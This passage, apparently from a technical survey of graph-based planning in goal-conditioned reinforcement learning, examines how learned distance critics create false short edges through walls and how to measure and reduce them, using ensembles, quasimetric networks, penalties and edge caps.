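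Eysenbach and colleagues compared SoRB with SPTM in the simulated house and found that good short-range behaviour was not enough to reach distant goals reliably. Without a graph, SPTM's policy reached more goals than SoRB's. In SoRB's planner, SPTM's policy did as well as SoRB's own, probably because the two were equally good over short distances. Yet the complete SPTM system did much worse than SoRB on distant goals. The main remaining difference was that SoRB's distances were a better guide to which goals the policy could reach. SPTM uses separate networks for its policy and its distances, so this comparison does not test one critic in both roles.

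## How to measure false short edges before trusting a plan

The most direct way to find false short edges is to have the policy attempt a sample of trips, but this requires access to the environment. Some other checks need a map with the true positions, while others need only the critic's predictions.

### Does "near" mean that the policy gets there?

The planner treats two states as near if their learned distance is below the length cap. A developer can test these predictions by having the policy attempt trips between pairs of states within a fixed number of steps. Precision is the share of trips predicted to be short that the policy completes, so low precision means the graph has false edges. Recall is the share of trips the policy completes that were predicted to be short, so low recall means the graph lacks useful edges. Raising the cap increases recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting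 precision against recall for every possible cap gives a precision-recall curve. The area under it is 1 if the critic assigns a shorter distance to every trip the policy completes than to any trip it fails.

Eysenbach and colleagues used this area to compare SoRB with SPTM. SoRB predicts a number of steps and SPTM predicts how likely two images are to be close, but the comparison is fair because the curve depends only on how each method ranks the pairs. Averaged over five random seeds, the area was 22% larger for SoRB. The two policies did equally well with SoRB's waypoints, so SoRB most likely succeeded more often because of its distances. Eysenbach and colleagues were not surprised, because SPTM learns its distances from random movement, whereas SoRB learns them for the policy that will travel between the waypoints.

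For a particular graph, precision at the cap the planner uses is more informative than the area under the curve, which covers all possible caps. The area also ignores scale. If a critic halved every distance, the curve would stay the same, but a cap of 3 steps would let in trips of almost 6.

To estimate that precision, testing edges from the graph is better than testing random pairs of states. If one pair in 1,000 produces a false edge, 1,000 random trips would include only about one of them. Even if 90 of a graph's 9,000 edges (1%) were false, a random sample of 300 edges would contain no false ones about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. It is also worth testing some edges on planned paths, which are more likely to be false than edges chosen at random because the search favours edges that are too short.

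### A low error rate can still fill the graph with false edges

Most pairs of states are far apart, so a critic can be right about nearly all of them and still produce a bad graph. With 1,000 states, there are 999,000 ordered pairs. Suppose 8,000 of these are near and the critic recognises all of them. If it wrongly rates 0.1% of the other 991,000 as near, it is still 99.9% accurate over all pairs, but it adds 991 false edges, which are 11% of the graph's edges.

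The problem gets worse in larger environments. A maze ten times the size, with remembered states at the same density, would have 10,000 states and about 80,000 near pairs, but almost 100 million far pairs. The same 0.1% error rate would produce about 99,900 false edges, or 56% of all edges in the graph. Adding states to the original maze would not raise this percentage, because the numbers of near and far pairs would grow in proportion.

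The graphs that Emmons and colleagues built in ViZDoom have similar proportions. With all 20,100 images as nodes, the graph had 1,734,524 edges, only 0.43% of the ordered pairs. If the classifier had wrongly rated 0.1% of all pairs as near, those errors would make up 23% of the edges.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues measured this effect in ten simulated homes and commercial buildings (*Unordered Landmark Visual Navigation*, 2026). They built graphs from unordered photos and compared the edges with the true connections in the simulator. For one set of graphs, they used ViNT, a navigation network that predicts how many time steps separate two images, and kept the top two or five matches. Their own method searches for similar images, checks that enough local features match, and prunes the graph.

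| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViNT, top 2 | 52% | 68% | 99.5% |
| ViNT, top 5 | 27% | 82% | 98.2% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 71% | 77% | 99.7% |

With five matches, almost three quarters of the edges were wrong, although accuracy was above 98%. The table puts ViNT at a slight disadvantage because ViNT normally works with images in the order a robot recorded them. The table also measures whether places are connected, not whether a policy can travel between them.

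### Comparing edges with the true map

In a simulator, the developer usually knows the true position of every state, even if the agent does not. Emmons and colleagues used these positions to plot a histogram of edge lengths in ViZDoom after each stage of building the graph. Edges should only link nearby places, so the long ones are probably false, and the histogram shows how many each stage removes. They also split all 404 million pairs of images into close and distant pairs and plotted the learned distances for each group. Distant pairs with short learned distances can become false edges.

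A histogram of straight-line lengths can expose false edges between identical walls in different parts of a maze, but it misses an edge through a thin wall, because that edge is short in a straight line. To catch those edges, the developer needs the length of the route around the wall. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a U-shaped maze into small cells and links free neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones if the move causes no collision. The shortest path through the cells gives the true route length, which the paper compares with the learned distance for 100,128 pairs of positions. In an open room, the straight-line distance is nearly as good a reference.

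The same paper also uses route lengths to test how well learned distances choose a waypoint. Each draw has a start, a goal and 32 candidate positions. The test picks the candidate with the smallest sum of learned distances from the start and to the goal, as shortest-path search would if it could choose only one waypoint. In 20,000 draws for each of five trained networks, the chosen candidate lay on the way to the goal 28.6% to 33.0% of the time. Two other ways of ranking the candidates did worse.

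*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* reports a much better result for OGBench's medium point maze, where none of the graph's 994,834 edges between similar images crosses a wall. But the same distance measure is poor over long trips. Its rank correlation with the true walking distance (1 would mean the same order) is 0.97 for states close to the goal and 0.17 for states far from it. The edges are reliable because the planner links an image only to its ten nearest neighbours, and only if they are about as similar as two images five steps apart on a recorded trip. A result like this therefore applies only to the linking rule and maze that were tested.

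A map of positions also leaves out the rest of the state. Two states can have the same position even though the agent is moving in opposite directions, or an object it has to push is in a different place. An edge between them would have length zero on the map, even if the agent needed many steps to get from one to the other.

Without a map, recorded trips can show that a learned distance is too long, but not that it is too short. If the agent once went from one state to another in 40 steps, the true distance is at most 40, assuming that the environment is predictable. A learned distance of 60 is then too long, but a learned distance of 5 could be correct, because the recorded trip might have been a detour.

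### Checking the distances against each other

The critic's distances can also be checked for consistency, without a map or any trips. True distances obey the triangle inequality:

$$d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$$

A false short edge can break this rule. In the corridor example, the critic predicts 3 steps from place 2 to place 11, 3 steps from 11 to 12, and 30 steps from 2 to 12. The direct distance is 24 steps longer than the two legs combined. At least one of the three distances must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the violation alone. It could be the short one from 2 to 11 or the long one from 2 to 12.

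Opryshko and colleagues measured violations for GCIQL, QRL and HIQL in two giant mazes with "stitch" data. HIQL is related to GCIQL but uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them. They sampled a million random triplets of states, and another million in which all three distances were below the threshold where TTGS starts to penalise edges (12 or 24 steps in these mazes). The results are averages over eight random seeds, and the size of a violation is averaged only over the triplets that broke the rule.

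| Method and maze | Violations, all triplets | Average size (steps) | Violations, short distances | Average size (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL, humanoid | 0.2% | 585.7 | 13.4% | 3.1 |
| HIQL, ant | 1.3% | 587.8 | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, humanoid | 0.4% | 575.6 | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| GCIQL, ant | 5.6% | 574.9 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| QRL, humanoid | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| QRL, ant | 0.7% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

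For HIQL and GCIQL, triangle inequality violations are more common among short distances, but they are small. The huge violations among all triplets may come mostly from distances that are too long. With g = 0.99, TTGS clips values at −99.999, which corresponds to a distance of about 1,146 steps. If a trip really takes 600 steps, the critic may correctly predict 300 for each half but give the whole trip a value that is 0.24 too low. The direct distance then becomes 1,146 steps, which is 546 more than the sum of the two halves.

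The small violations at short range suggest that ordinary noise is low, but the test is poorly suited to finding false short edges. It uses only distances below 12 steps, so no violation can reach 12 steps. It also leaves out the triplets that would expose a false edge most clearly. In the corridor, the false edge causes violations in eight of the 1,320 ordered triplets of different places (0.6%). Each of the eight includes a distance of at least 18 steps, so the test would miss them all.

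A developer could instead check each edge against every other state. For 9,000 edges and 1,000 states, that takes about 9 million comparisons, using only distances the critic already predicted to build the graph. Edges with large violations would be good candidates to test in the environment.

Distances can satisfy the triangle inequality perfectly and still be wrong. Straight-line distance, for example, always satisfies it but ignores walls. Aliasing can also produce consistent errors. If places 2 and 11 look identical, the critic can give them the same distance to every other place, and the fact that they are far apart cannot be detected from the distances alone. The check is almost meaningless for QRL, because its network has the inequality built in.

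### The largest hop on the planned path

Opryshko and colleagues propose another check that needs no trips, meant to predict whether TTGS will help on a new task. It takes the longest hop on the planned path and divides it by the direct learned distance from start to goal. For a start $s_0$, waypoints $p_0$ to $p_L$ and a goal g, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\max\left(d(s_0,p_0),\, d(p_0,p_1),\, \dots,\, d(p_L,g)\right)}{d(s_0,g)}$$

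A low ratio means every hop is much shorter than the whole trip. If the ratio is high, at least one hop covers much of the trip, so the planner has found no good waypoints for that stretch.

For GCIQL, the ratio was between 0.04 and 0.22 in six maze tasks and between 0.46 and 0.62 in three tasks where a robot arm manipulates objects. TTGS brought large gains in most of the mazes and almost none in the manipulation tasks. The paper suggests a dividing line of about 0.4, but any value between 0.22 and 0.45 would separate the two groups equally well, so these nine tasks give little evidence for 0.4 in particular.

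The giant humanoid maze with "stitch" data is an exception. Its ratio is 0.112, lower than in the medium ant and point mazes, but TTGS did not improve GCIQL's success there. The waypoints were close enough together, but the policy was unreliable even on short hops. Opryshko and colleagues therefore describe a low ratio as necessary but not sufficient.

The ratio detects gaps in the remembered states but not false short edges, because a false short edge never looks like a long hop. In the corridor, the correct route from 1 to 12 has hops of 3 steps and a direct distance of 33, which gives a ratio of 0.09. The route through the false edge also has hops of 3 steps, so its ratio is the same.

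A false edge can even hide a gap in the agent's memory. If the agent had no memory of places 6 to 9, the correct route would include a 15-step hop from 5 to 10, and the ratio would rise to 0.45. But with the false edge in the graph, the planner would choose 1-2-11-12 instead, and the ratio would drop back to 0.09.

Comparing the plan's total length with the critic's estimate of the direct distance would be more useful. In the corridor, the plan through the false edge totals 9 steps, while the critic predicts 33 for the direct trip. Such a large difference is a reason to test the edges on the path, but it is only a warning because critics are often wrong about long distances.

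### Working out why a run failed

If the agent fails to reach its goal, the graph may contain a false edge, the policy may have failed on a hop that was possible, or the agent may have misjudged its position. These failures can look the same from outside. An agent stuck against a wall might be trying to follow an edge that passes through it, or it might have missed a doorway on a valid route.

It is best to check the agent's estimated position first, because a mistake there makes the rest of the plan irrelevant. With a map, the developer can check whether the planner's starting node is really close to the agent. *Scaling Local Control to Large-Scale Topological Navigation* (2019) notes that SPTM's planning sometimes fails when the agent has to match its current view to a remembered image. Ren and colleagues test position estimates separately from the graph and navigation by checking how often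 their system picks the node that is truly nearest.

*SeanNet* (2021), which trains a network to recognise places in rooms where objects have moved, sorts failed runs by an explicit rule. A run counts as a localisation failure if the robot does not detect that it has reached its current waypoint, or registers an arrival when it has not reached it. If the robot makes neither mistake but still does not arrive within 12 steps, the run counts as a navigation failure. Collisions are a separate category. The rule has no category for false edges, so a run in which the robot followed one would normally be counted under navigation or collision. For a planner with learned distances, the developer also needs to measure the true route length of the edge where the run ended.

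If there is no map, the agent can repeat the hop. One failure is weak evidence when false edges are rare. Suppose that 1% of the edges are false, that the policy never crosses a false edge, and that it completes 95% of the other hops. After one failed attempt, the probability that the edge is false is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

After two failures it is 0.80, and after three it is 0.99, assuming the attempts are independent. A policy that gets stuck at the same corner every time would also fail three times in a row, and the edge would look false even though the route was open.

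The same policy would fail on many long plans even if the graph had no false edges. If it completes 95% of its hops, it completes a 20-hop path only 36% of the time. This is consistent with the failed TTGS runs, most of which Opryshko and colleagues attributed to the policy. But an agent could also get stuck near a waypoint because an edge goes through a wall. Aliasing, the main problem in ViZDoom, was less likely in the TTGS runs because most of the mazes used to test TTGS give the agent its coordinates.

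## Training and combining distance estimates so that fewer are too short

A planner has fewer false edges to deal with if the critic underestimates fewer distances. SoRB tries to reduce these underestimates by having its critics predict probabilities instead of a single number and by combining the predictions of three critics. Later researchers changed the images the network compares, the pairs it trains on and the network's structure.

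### A probability for each step count

SoRB's critic has N bins, one for each distance from 1 to N steps, and the last bin also covers all longer distances. An ordinary critic has no correct finite value to output for an unreachable goal, but SoRB's can put all its probability in the last bin.

During training, the target for a state comes from the prediction for the next state. Being one step further back adds one step to every possible distance, so each probability moves up one bin. If $Q_1$ to $Q_N$ are the probabilities for the next state, the target is

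$$(0,\ Q_1,\ Q_2,\ \dots,\ Q_{N-2},\ Q_{N-1} + Q_N)$$

The last two probabilities merge because a goal at least N − 1 steps from the next state is at least N steps from the current one. If the agent has reached the goal, the target is (1, 0, ..., 0). Training reduces the difference between the target and predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

Take a critic with five bins and a goal that no state can reach. Suppose the untrained network gives every bin a probability of 0.2 for every state, and that each update covers all states at once. Counting the last bin as 5 steps, the estimate changes as follows:

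| Updates | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The distance estimate reaches its maximum after four updates and stays there, whereas an ordinary critic's value would keep falling by 1 with every update.

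The bins also let a small probability of a long distance block an edge. Suppose the last bin counts as 20 steps, and the critic puts probability p on it and the rest on 2 steps. The expected distance is 2(1 − p) + 20p, which is below SoRB's cap of 3 only if p is less than 1/18, or about 5.6%. But the critic can still put nearly all of the probability on 2 steps for a pair that is 60 steps apart, and then the bins don't block the edge.

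When Eysenbach and colleagues trained SoRB without the distributional critic, it did worse than a policy that acted at random. This is strong evidence that an ordinary critic trains badly on undiscounted rewards. It is weaker evidence about false short edges, because the policy in the house experiments picks its actions using the same critic, so a badly trained critic would have made the policy worse too. Discounting is another way to keep values finite, and Opryshko and colleagues planned successfully with ordinary critics trained this way.

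### Three critics instead of one

SoRB trains three critics with separate weights, computes each one's expected distance for a pair of states and keeps the longest. This imitates the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to resampled data. SoRB does not resample the data, so its critics differ only through the randomness of training.

For goals at least 10 steps away, the ensemble raised success by 10–20%. Eysenbach and colleagues had expected the largest gain at long distances, since they introduced the ensemble to correct errors about distant pairs. They also call ensembles "crucial" for planning with images, but this experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

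An ensemble helps only to the extent that its critics make different mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-state graph gets an edge only when all three critics rate a pair of states as near, and each critic wrongly does so for 1% of the 999,000 ordered pairs. If the errors are independent, all three critics are wrong about the same pair one time in a million ($0.01^3$), so the graph contains about one false edge, compared with about 10,000 if the critics are identical.

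Real critics share some errors but not others. If all the critics are wrong on the same 0.1% of pairs and each also makes independent errors on another 0.9%, the ensemble removes nearly all of the independent errors but leaves about 1,000 false edges that a fourth critic would not remove.

To speed up training, Eysenbach and colleagues tried sharing convolutional layers, which extract features from an image, among the three critics. The critics' predictions became highly correlated and the wormholes came back. This makes sense, because if the shared layers give two places the same features, all three critics receive the same misleading input.

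Eysenbach and colleagues were more surprised that the average of the three distances worked as well as the longest. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the cap is only 3 steps. If two critics predict 2 steps and the third predicts 20, the average is 8, well above the cap. As long as every estimate is at least 1 step, one critic predicting 7 or more is enough to prevent the edge.

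The average also keeps more of the correct edges. Suppose the true distance is 2.5 steps and the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 step. A single estimate is below the cap 69% of the time, the average of three is below it 81% of the time, and the longest of three only 33% of the time.

With a higher cap, averaging the estimates would protect less against false shortcuts. Emmons and colleagues used a cap of 10 steps for their sparse graph in PointEnv. Estimates of 2, 2 and 20 average 8, which is under that cap, while the longest estimate is over it.

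Eysenbach and colleagues also tried to combine the critics' probabilities before computing an expected distance. Keeping the lowest probability in each bin does not work, because the results no longer add up to 1. They therefore used cumulative probabilities, which amounts to taking, for every k, the highest of the critics' probabilities that the trip needs at least k steps. The method worked poorly, and they give no reason.

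It may have been too pessimistic. The expected value of a distance D is

$$E[D] = \sum_{k \ge 1} P(D \ge k)$$

Keeping the highest probability at every k therefore gives a distance at least as long as the longest of the separate expected distances, and often longer. For example, one critic might put 85% on 1 step and 15% on 10 steps, for an expected distance of 2.35 steps, while another puts 100% on 2 steps. The longer expected distance, 2.35, is below the cap, but the cumulative method gives 1 + 1 + 8 × 0.15 = 3.2 steps, which is above it, so the planner drops the edge.

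### Comparing several frames instead of one

Three critics given the same image cannot detect a difference that the image does not show. In ViZDoom, Emmons and colleagues instead used one network and gave it more images. To compare two states, they took the frames from two steps before to two steps after each state, computed the distance between every frame in one set and every frame in the other (up to 25 pairs), and kept the longest distance.

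SPTM had also combined several comparisons, but it used only 5 pairs and took the median. If the five distances are 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, the median is 1 and the maximum is 9. The median protects against occasional errors in either direction, while the maximum protects only against distances that are too short. Emmons and colleagues chose the maximum because their agent had explored at random and so recorded more views that looked alike.

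Two identical walls may have different surroundings. If the agent saw a doorway just before one wall and a corner just before the other, at least one pair of frames should look different. On the ViZDoom maps, comparing several pairs of frames reduced the false matches but did not eliminate them, and Emmons and colleagues report no success rates that isolate the effect.

Five frames may not be enough if the agent faced the wall in all of them, which can easily happen when it moves at random. Taking the maximum also lengthens distances that were already correct. If two states lie on the same steady walk, the outermost frames of their windows are four steps further apart than the states are.

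### Training on pairs that are far apart

Since most pairs in the graph never occur on the same trip, another remedy is to include such pairs in training as negatives, meaning examples that the network should rate as far apart. The near-or-far classifier in ViZDoom learns from labelled negatives. For SafetyGym, Emmons and colleagues used a contrastive method, which trains a network to recognise which images belong together. It turns each image into a vector z of 50 numbers and gives a pair the score

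$$f(z, z') = z^{T} W z'$$

where W is a matrix that the network learns. Training raises the score for two images from the same short stretch of a recording and lowers it for an image paired with random images from the buffer. The distance is $e^{-f}$, so a high score means a short distance.

The network learns directly from the negatives that pairs from different parts of the maze are usually far apart. Some random pairs are near, and labeling them as far makes the network overestimate their distances, but this is rare in a large maze. In the earlier example, 8,000 of 999,000 pairs were near, so a random negative would be wrong 0.8% of the time.

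Negatives don't help distinguish two places that produce the same image. These scores can rank pairs by closeness, but they aren't step counts, so the planner can't add them up along a path to find how many steps it takes.

### Lowering the value of random pairs

A critic that learns step counts cannot use negatives so simply, because nobody knows the true distance of a random pair. Ke and colleagues therefore don't set a target for such pairs. Their method, CGCIVL (2025), adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

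$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \eta\, E[V(s, g)]$$

The average is over randomly chosen states s and goals g, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing the loss now lowers the values of these random pairs, which makes their learned distances longer.

The usual loss pulls in the other direction for pairs with good evidence. In a simplified case with squared error and a fixed target y, suppose the usual loss samples a pair with frequency p and the penalty samples it with frequency q. The two balance at

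$$V = y - \eta\,\frac{q}{p}$$

This assumes the squared error carries a factor of ½. Pairs that occur often on recorded trips have a large p and lose little value. If the usual loss never updates a pair, nothing balances the penalty and the pair's value keeps falling.

In Ke and colleagues' example, the policy at A chose the dead end C because the value of C stayed at 0. Once the penalty lowers that value below −1, going to C from A is worth less than −2, so the route through B, worth exactly −2, is better.

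The penalty also affects pairs that the agent could connect by joining several recorded trips. A planner needs the distances between these pairs, so overestimating them would be a serious problem. To limit how much the penalty lengthens them, CGCIVL uses a network that satisfies the triangle inequality. If the network has correctly learned that A to B takes 1 step and B to the goal takes 1 step, its estimate from A to the goal cannot exceed 2 steps, however large the penalty.

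Enforcing the inequality from the start can slow learning, because a critic's intermediate estimates do not naturally satisfy it. Ke and colleagues therefore train two networks. The first is unrestricted and learns from rewards as usual. The second has the inequality built in, copies the first network's values and applies the penalty. The first network then moves towards the second's values for random pairs. Without the copying step, success fell sharply, and it fell most with "stitch" data.

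Other experiments support Ke and colleagues' account of the problem. More random goals did not help GCIVL with "stitch" data in the large point maze, but they clearly improved CGCIVL. In the giant point maze, CGCIVL did badly with no penalty or too large a penalty, so η needs tuning for each task. The experiments measured whether a policy reached its goal, and Ke and colleagues did not build a graph or count false short edges.

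### Building in the triangle inequality

A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and is zero from any state to itself, but may differ by direction. True step counts form a quasimetric, so a network that can only represent quasimetrics seems a natural choice.

QRL, the quasimetric method that did well on Kang and colleagues' maps, is trained to push random pairs of states as far apart as possible while holding each recorded step to a distance of at most 1. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains that, because of the triangle inequality, the learned distance from one state to another then cannot exceed the length of any path of such steps between them.

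In the corridor example, the steps between neighbouring places limit the learned distance from place 2 to place 11 to 27 steps, and the objective pushes it up towards that limit. The thin wall between the two places does not shorten this distance, because no recorded step crosses it. If no recorded path connects two states, nothing limits their distance and it keeps growing. With ideal training and predictable actions, QRL would therefore produce no false short edges.

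This argument fails if the results of actions are random. If the recordings from the teleport maze contain one jump from the black hole to the best exit, the constraint caps that distance at 1 step, even though the agent arrives there only one time in three.

Distances can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be wrong. *NFTR* (2026) notes that a network with the inequality built in satisfies it before any training. Setting every distance to zero also satisfies it. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a collapse of this kind. Its method requires a distance of zero between a state and the same state combined with an action. When training enforced this with a simple regression loss, the network quickly reduced all its internal representations to zero and learned no useful distances. The method uses a gentler loss to prevent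 this.

Enforcing the triangle inequality can also spread an error. Suppose the network predicts 3 steps from place 2 to place 11 and the correct 3 steps between neighbours. The predicted distance from 1 to 12 can then be at most 9 steps, although the true distance is 33. All 19 forward pairs whose plans used the false edge would have direct distances that are too short. With a cap of 7 steps, the planner would draw false edges from 1 to 11, 2 to 10, 2 to 12 and 3 to 11, as well as the original. An ordinary network could still predict the correct 33 steps from 1 to 12, and the conflict with the 9-step route would reveal the error.

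The correction can also raise an estimate that is too short. If the network has firmly learned that 2 to 12 takes 30 steps and 11 to 12 takes 3, the distance from 2 to 11 has to be at least 27. Whether the long estimate falls or the short one rises depends on the training, and QRL's objective favours raising the short one.

Researchers have also tried to guarantee that any remaining errors make the distance too long rather than too short. In *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Giammarino and Qureshi limit how quickly the learned distance can change from one position to the next. They show that it is then longer than the true distance, but by no more than a factor of 1 + ε. The result assumes a network that can approximate any quasimetric. It is also about randomly drawn pairs, so rare exceptions remain possible, and a single one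 can make a planner go wrong.

### How well the new critics work

In 2026, Kang and colleagues compared several of these methods on OGBench and proposed their own, LAVL. In LAVL, one network maps states and another maps goals to points in a 64-dimensional space. The learned value is the negative of the straight-line distance between the state's point and the goal's point. Because the two networks differ, the distance doesn't have to be a quasimetric.

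LAVL also penalises large changes in value between consecutive recorded states. This smooths the values along the agent's paths but not across walls, since the agent never passes through a wall. In the giant point maze, the penalty raised the success rate from 35% to 95%.

The table shows success rates in the giant mazes with "stitch" data and in two tasks where a robot arm handles objects. It includes HIQL because LAVL and CGCIVL build on its two-level policy.

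| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Humanoid maze | Single cube | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 42% |
| HIQL | 0% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 38% |
| QRL | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| CGCIVL, reported by Ke and colleagues | 81% | 36% | 34% | 84% | 77% |
| CGCIVL, rerun by Kang and colleagues | 47% | 8% | 15% | 23% | 56% |
| LAVL | 95% | 82% | 80% | 83% | 88% |

The two rows for CGCIVL differ so much because the official code has options that change the method from task to task. One option supplies hand-picked features as subgoals, such as the agent's coordinates in a maze, and another replaces the two-level policy with a single policy. Kang and colleagues turned both options off for every task. Their results allow a fairer comparison between methods, while Ke and colleagues' results measure how well CGCIVL performs with task-specific choices.

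QRL does well with the point but fails with the ant and the humanoid in the giant mazes, and it almost never succeeds with the robot arm. Kang and colleagues attribute the robot-arm failures mainly to QRL's objective, because GCIVL with the same quasimetric network did not collapse there. But the network can also hurt performance. When they put quasimetric networks into LAVL, success in the scene task fell from 88% to below 20%. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) similarly describes the multistep method from 2025 as better at joining short recordings into long routes, but sometimes sensitive to tasks that don't fit the quasimetric assumption.

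Giammarino and Qureshi's method does better than QRL in the three giant "stitch" mazes, scoring 57%, 61% and 69%. But these figures come from the best test during training, whereas OGBench averages the last three tests. Scored the same way, LAVL reached 98%, 85% and 85%.

None of these policies searches a graph. A better critic may produce fewer false short edges, but the success rates don't measure how many fewer or establish that a planner needs a better critic. When Opryshko and colleagues added TTGS to HIQL, success in the same three mazes rose from 0%, 1% and 4% to 81%, 79% and 78%, close to LAVL's results except in the point maze. TTGS used HIQL's existing critic without further training or an added ensemble, but it penalised long edges. Opryshko and colleagues suggest combining several noisy estimates as future work.

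### Longer true edges and shared blind spots

Any rule that favours longer distances also removes correct edges. In the earlier example with a true distance of 2.5 steps, keeping the longest of three estimates left only 33% of the edges below the cap. If a corridor had eleven such edges in a row and no alternatives, all eleven would survive about 5 times in a million under this rule, compared with 2% of the time with a single critic and 9% with the average of three estimates. Real graphs are much less fragile because they have many parallel edges, but a planner with a pessimistic critic needs more remembered states or a higher cap to keep its graph connected.

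Pessimism also fails when all the estimates are wrong in the same way. Emmons and colleagues used three distributional critics for SoRB in the thin-walled PointEnv maze and combined them pessimistically. SoRB's graph still contained edges through the walls, and SoRB reached only 28% of its goals, even after 400,000 steps of cleanup. Emmons and colleagues did not examine the critics separately, but all three probably made the same error, because they learned from the same data and networks of the same type tend to smooth over a thin wall in the same way.

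## Which edges to draw: length caps, neighbour limits and penalties

Some of the critic's distances will be too short no matter how it is trained, so a planner also needs a rule for which pairs of states to connect. A stricter rule keeps out more false edges, but it also leaves out more correct ones, which can break the graph into pieces with no path from start to goal.

### A cap on length

Eysenbach and colleagues capped SoRB's edges at 3 steps because they had less success with both smaller and larger values. If the cap is too small, the search finds no path, and the policy has to act without waypoints. They say a cap that is too large makes the graph more likely to include a pair whose distance the critic has underestimated.

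A length cap can break the graph even when it is longer than the average gap between remembered positions. Suppose an agent remembers 100 random positions along a corridor 300 steps long. The average gap between neighbouring positions is 3 steps, and the share of gaps wider than c steps is roughly $e^{-c/3}$. A cap of 3 steps would leave about 37 breaks in the graph, and a cap of 10 would leave 3 or 4. The cap would have to be about 20 steps for the graph to be likely to have no breaks. With 1,000 remembered positions, a cap of 3 would be enough. A maze with parallel routes is less fragile, but the cap must still be at least as long as the widest gap the agent has to cross.

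A larger cap lets in more false edges because a smaller error is enough to create one. For a pair 60 steps apart, the critic has to underestimate the distance by more than 57 steps to create a false edge with a cap of 3, but only by more than 40 with a cap of 20. If its errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 steps, this would happen for about one in 14,000 such pairs with a cap of 3 and one in 260 with a cap of 20.

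Long edges can also cause problems when the critic estimates their length correctly. If the distances obey the triangle inequality, a chain of short edges is never shorter than a direct edge, so with a cap of 20 the search may give the policy subgoals 20 steps away. SoRB's policy was trained mostly on goals within 4 steps, which may be partly why a cap of 3 worked well.

A length cap that works for one graph may not work for another. In the thin-walled PointEnv maze, Emmons and colleagues used a cap of 10 steps for their own sparse graph but 6 for SoRB's, because SoRB's graph had more states in the same space. In ViZDoom they used a cap of 2, measured in a classifier's units rather than steps. They chose these values to keep the graph connected and as sparse as they wanted, and measured success only afterwards.

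### Letting each trip set its own cap

Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, removed the need to choose a cap by hand. For each trip, their method uses the smallest cap that still leaves a path from the agent's state to the goal, which keeps as few long edges as possible. An algorithm similar to Dijkstra's can find this cap quickly.

Their agent first explores without any goals, seeking out situations in which its learned models of the environment disagree. It collects 200,000 transitions this way, the equivalent of about two hours of real time. A critic then learns from these recordings, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a trip of d steps has the value $g^d$. Multiplying the values along a path adds up the distances:

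$$g^{d_1} \times g^{d_2} \times \dots \times g^{d_n} = g^{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}$$

The shortest path therefore has the largest product. (The paper's formula has a minimum where it should have a maximum.) The product replaces the critic's direct estimate for the whole trip, which is usually less reliable than its estimates for short hops.

Bagatella and Martius use a learned model of the environment to predict where various action sequences would lead, and the agent picks the sequence whose final state has the best corrected value. They do not give the agent waypoints. When they tried this in a maze, the next waypoint was often so close that the agent slowed down to avoid overshooting it.

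In that maze, the critic's original values were too high far from the goal. Some states had higher values than any the agent could reach from them, so it got stuck there. The corrected values were closer to the true ones along expert routes. Success rose considerably in the maze and in a task that involved pressing buttons in the right order, both of which require long plans.

Bagatella and Martius also compared their method with a version of SoRB that used fixed caps of 5, 10, 50 and 100 steps. Their method did much better, and SoRB sometimes did worse than planning without a graph. This is only weak evidence for the automatic cap, because the two methods also used the path differently. When choosing nodes, their method samples rarely visited places more often, and success on long tasks dropped sharply when they sampled uniformly instead.

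A false short edge can also make the automatic cap remove the correct path. In the corridor from the earlier examples, neighbouring places are 3 steps apart, and the critic wrongly predicts 3 steps from place 2 to place 11, through the wall. Suppose the agent has no memory of places 7 to 9 and wants to go from 6 to 10. The correct plan is a single 12-step hop. The false route, 6-5-4-3-2-11-10, goes back along the corridor and through the wall, with a predicted length of 18 steps. Without a cap, the search would pick the correct hop. But the false route connects the start to the goal using only 3-step edges, so the automatic cap would be just high enough to keep those edges and would remove the 12-step hop, leaving only the false route.

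Bagatella and Martius acknowledge that when the recordings are sparse, pruning may not remove all the bad estimates, and the corrected values can then repeat the critic's errors.

### A limit on neighbours

Another option is to keep only the edges from each node to its k nearest successors. Without this limit, a graph with n nodes can have up to n(n − 1) edges, false or correct. With it, the graph can have at most nk. For k = 5 and 1,000 nodes, the maximum falls from 999,000 edges to 5,000. Emmons and colleagues point out that the worst case then grows in proportion to the number of nodes instead of its square. They kept 5 successors per node in PointEnv and ViZDoom and 6 in SafetyGym, and found that this removed many of the edges the agent could not cross.

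Keeping only the successors with the shortest learned distances limits the number of false edges but not their share of the graph. Like the search, this rule favours underestimates. If a state has eight correct successors at predicted distances of 1 to 8 steps and the rule keeps five, it will drop a false successor predicted at 7 steps. But it will keep a false one predicted at 2 steps and drop a correct one instead.

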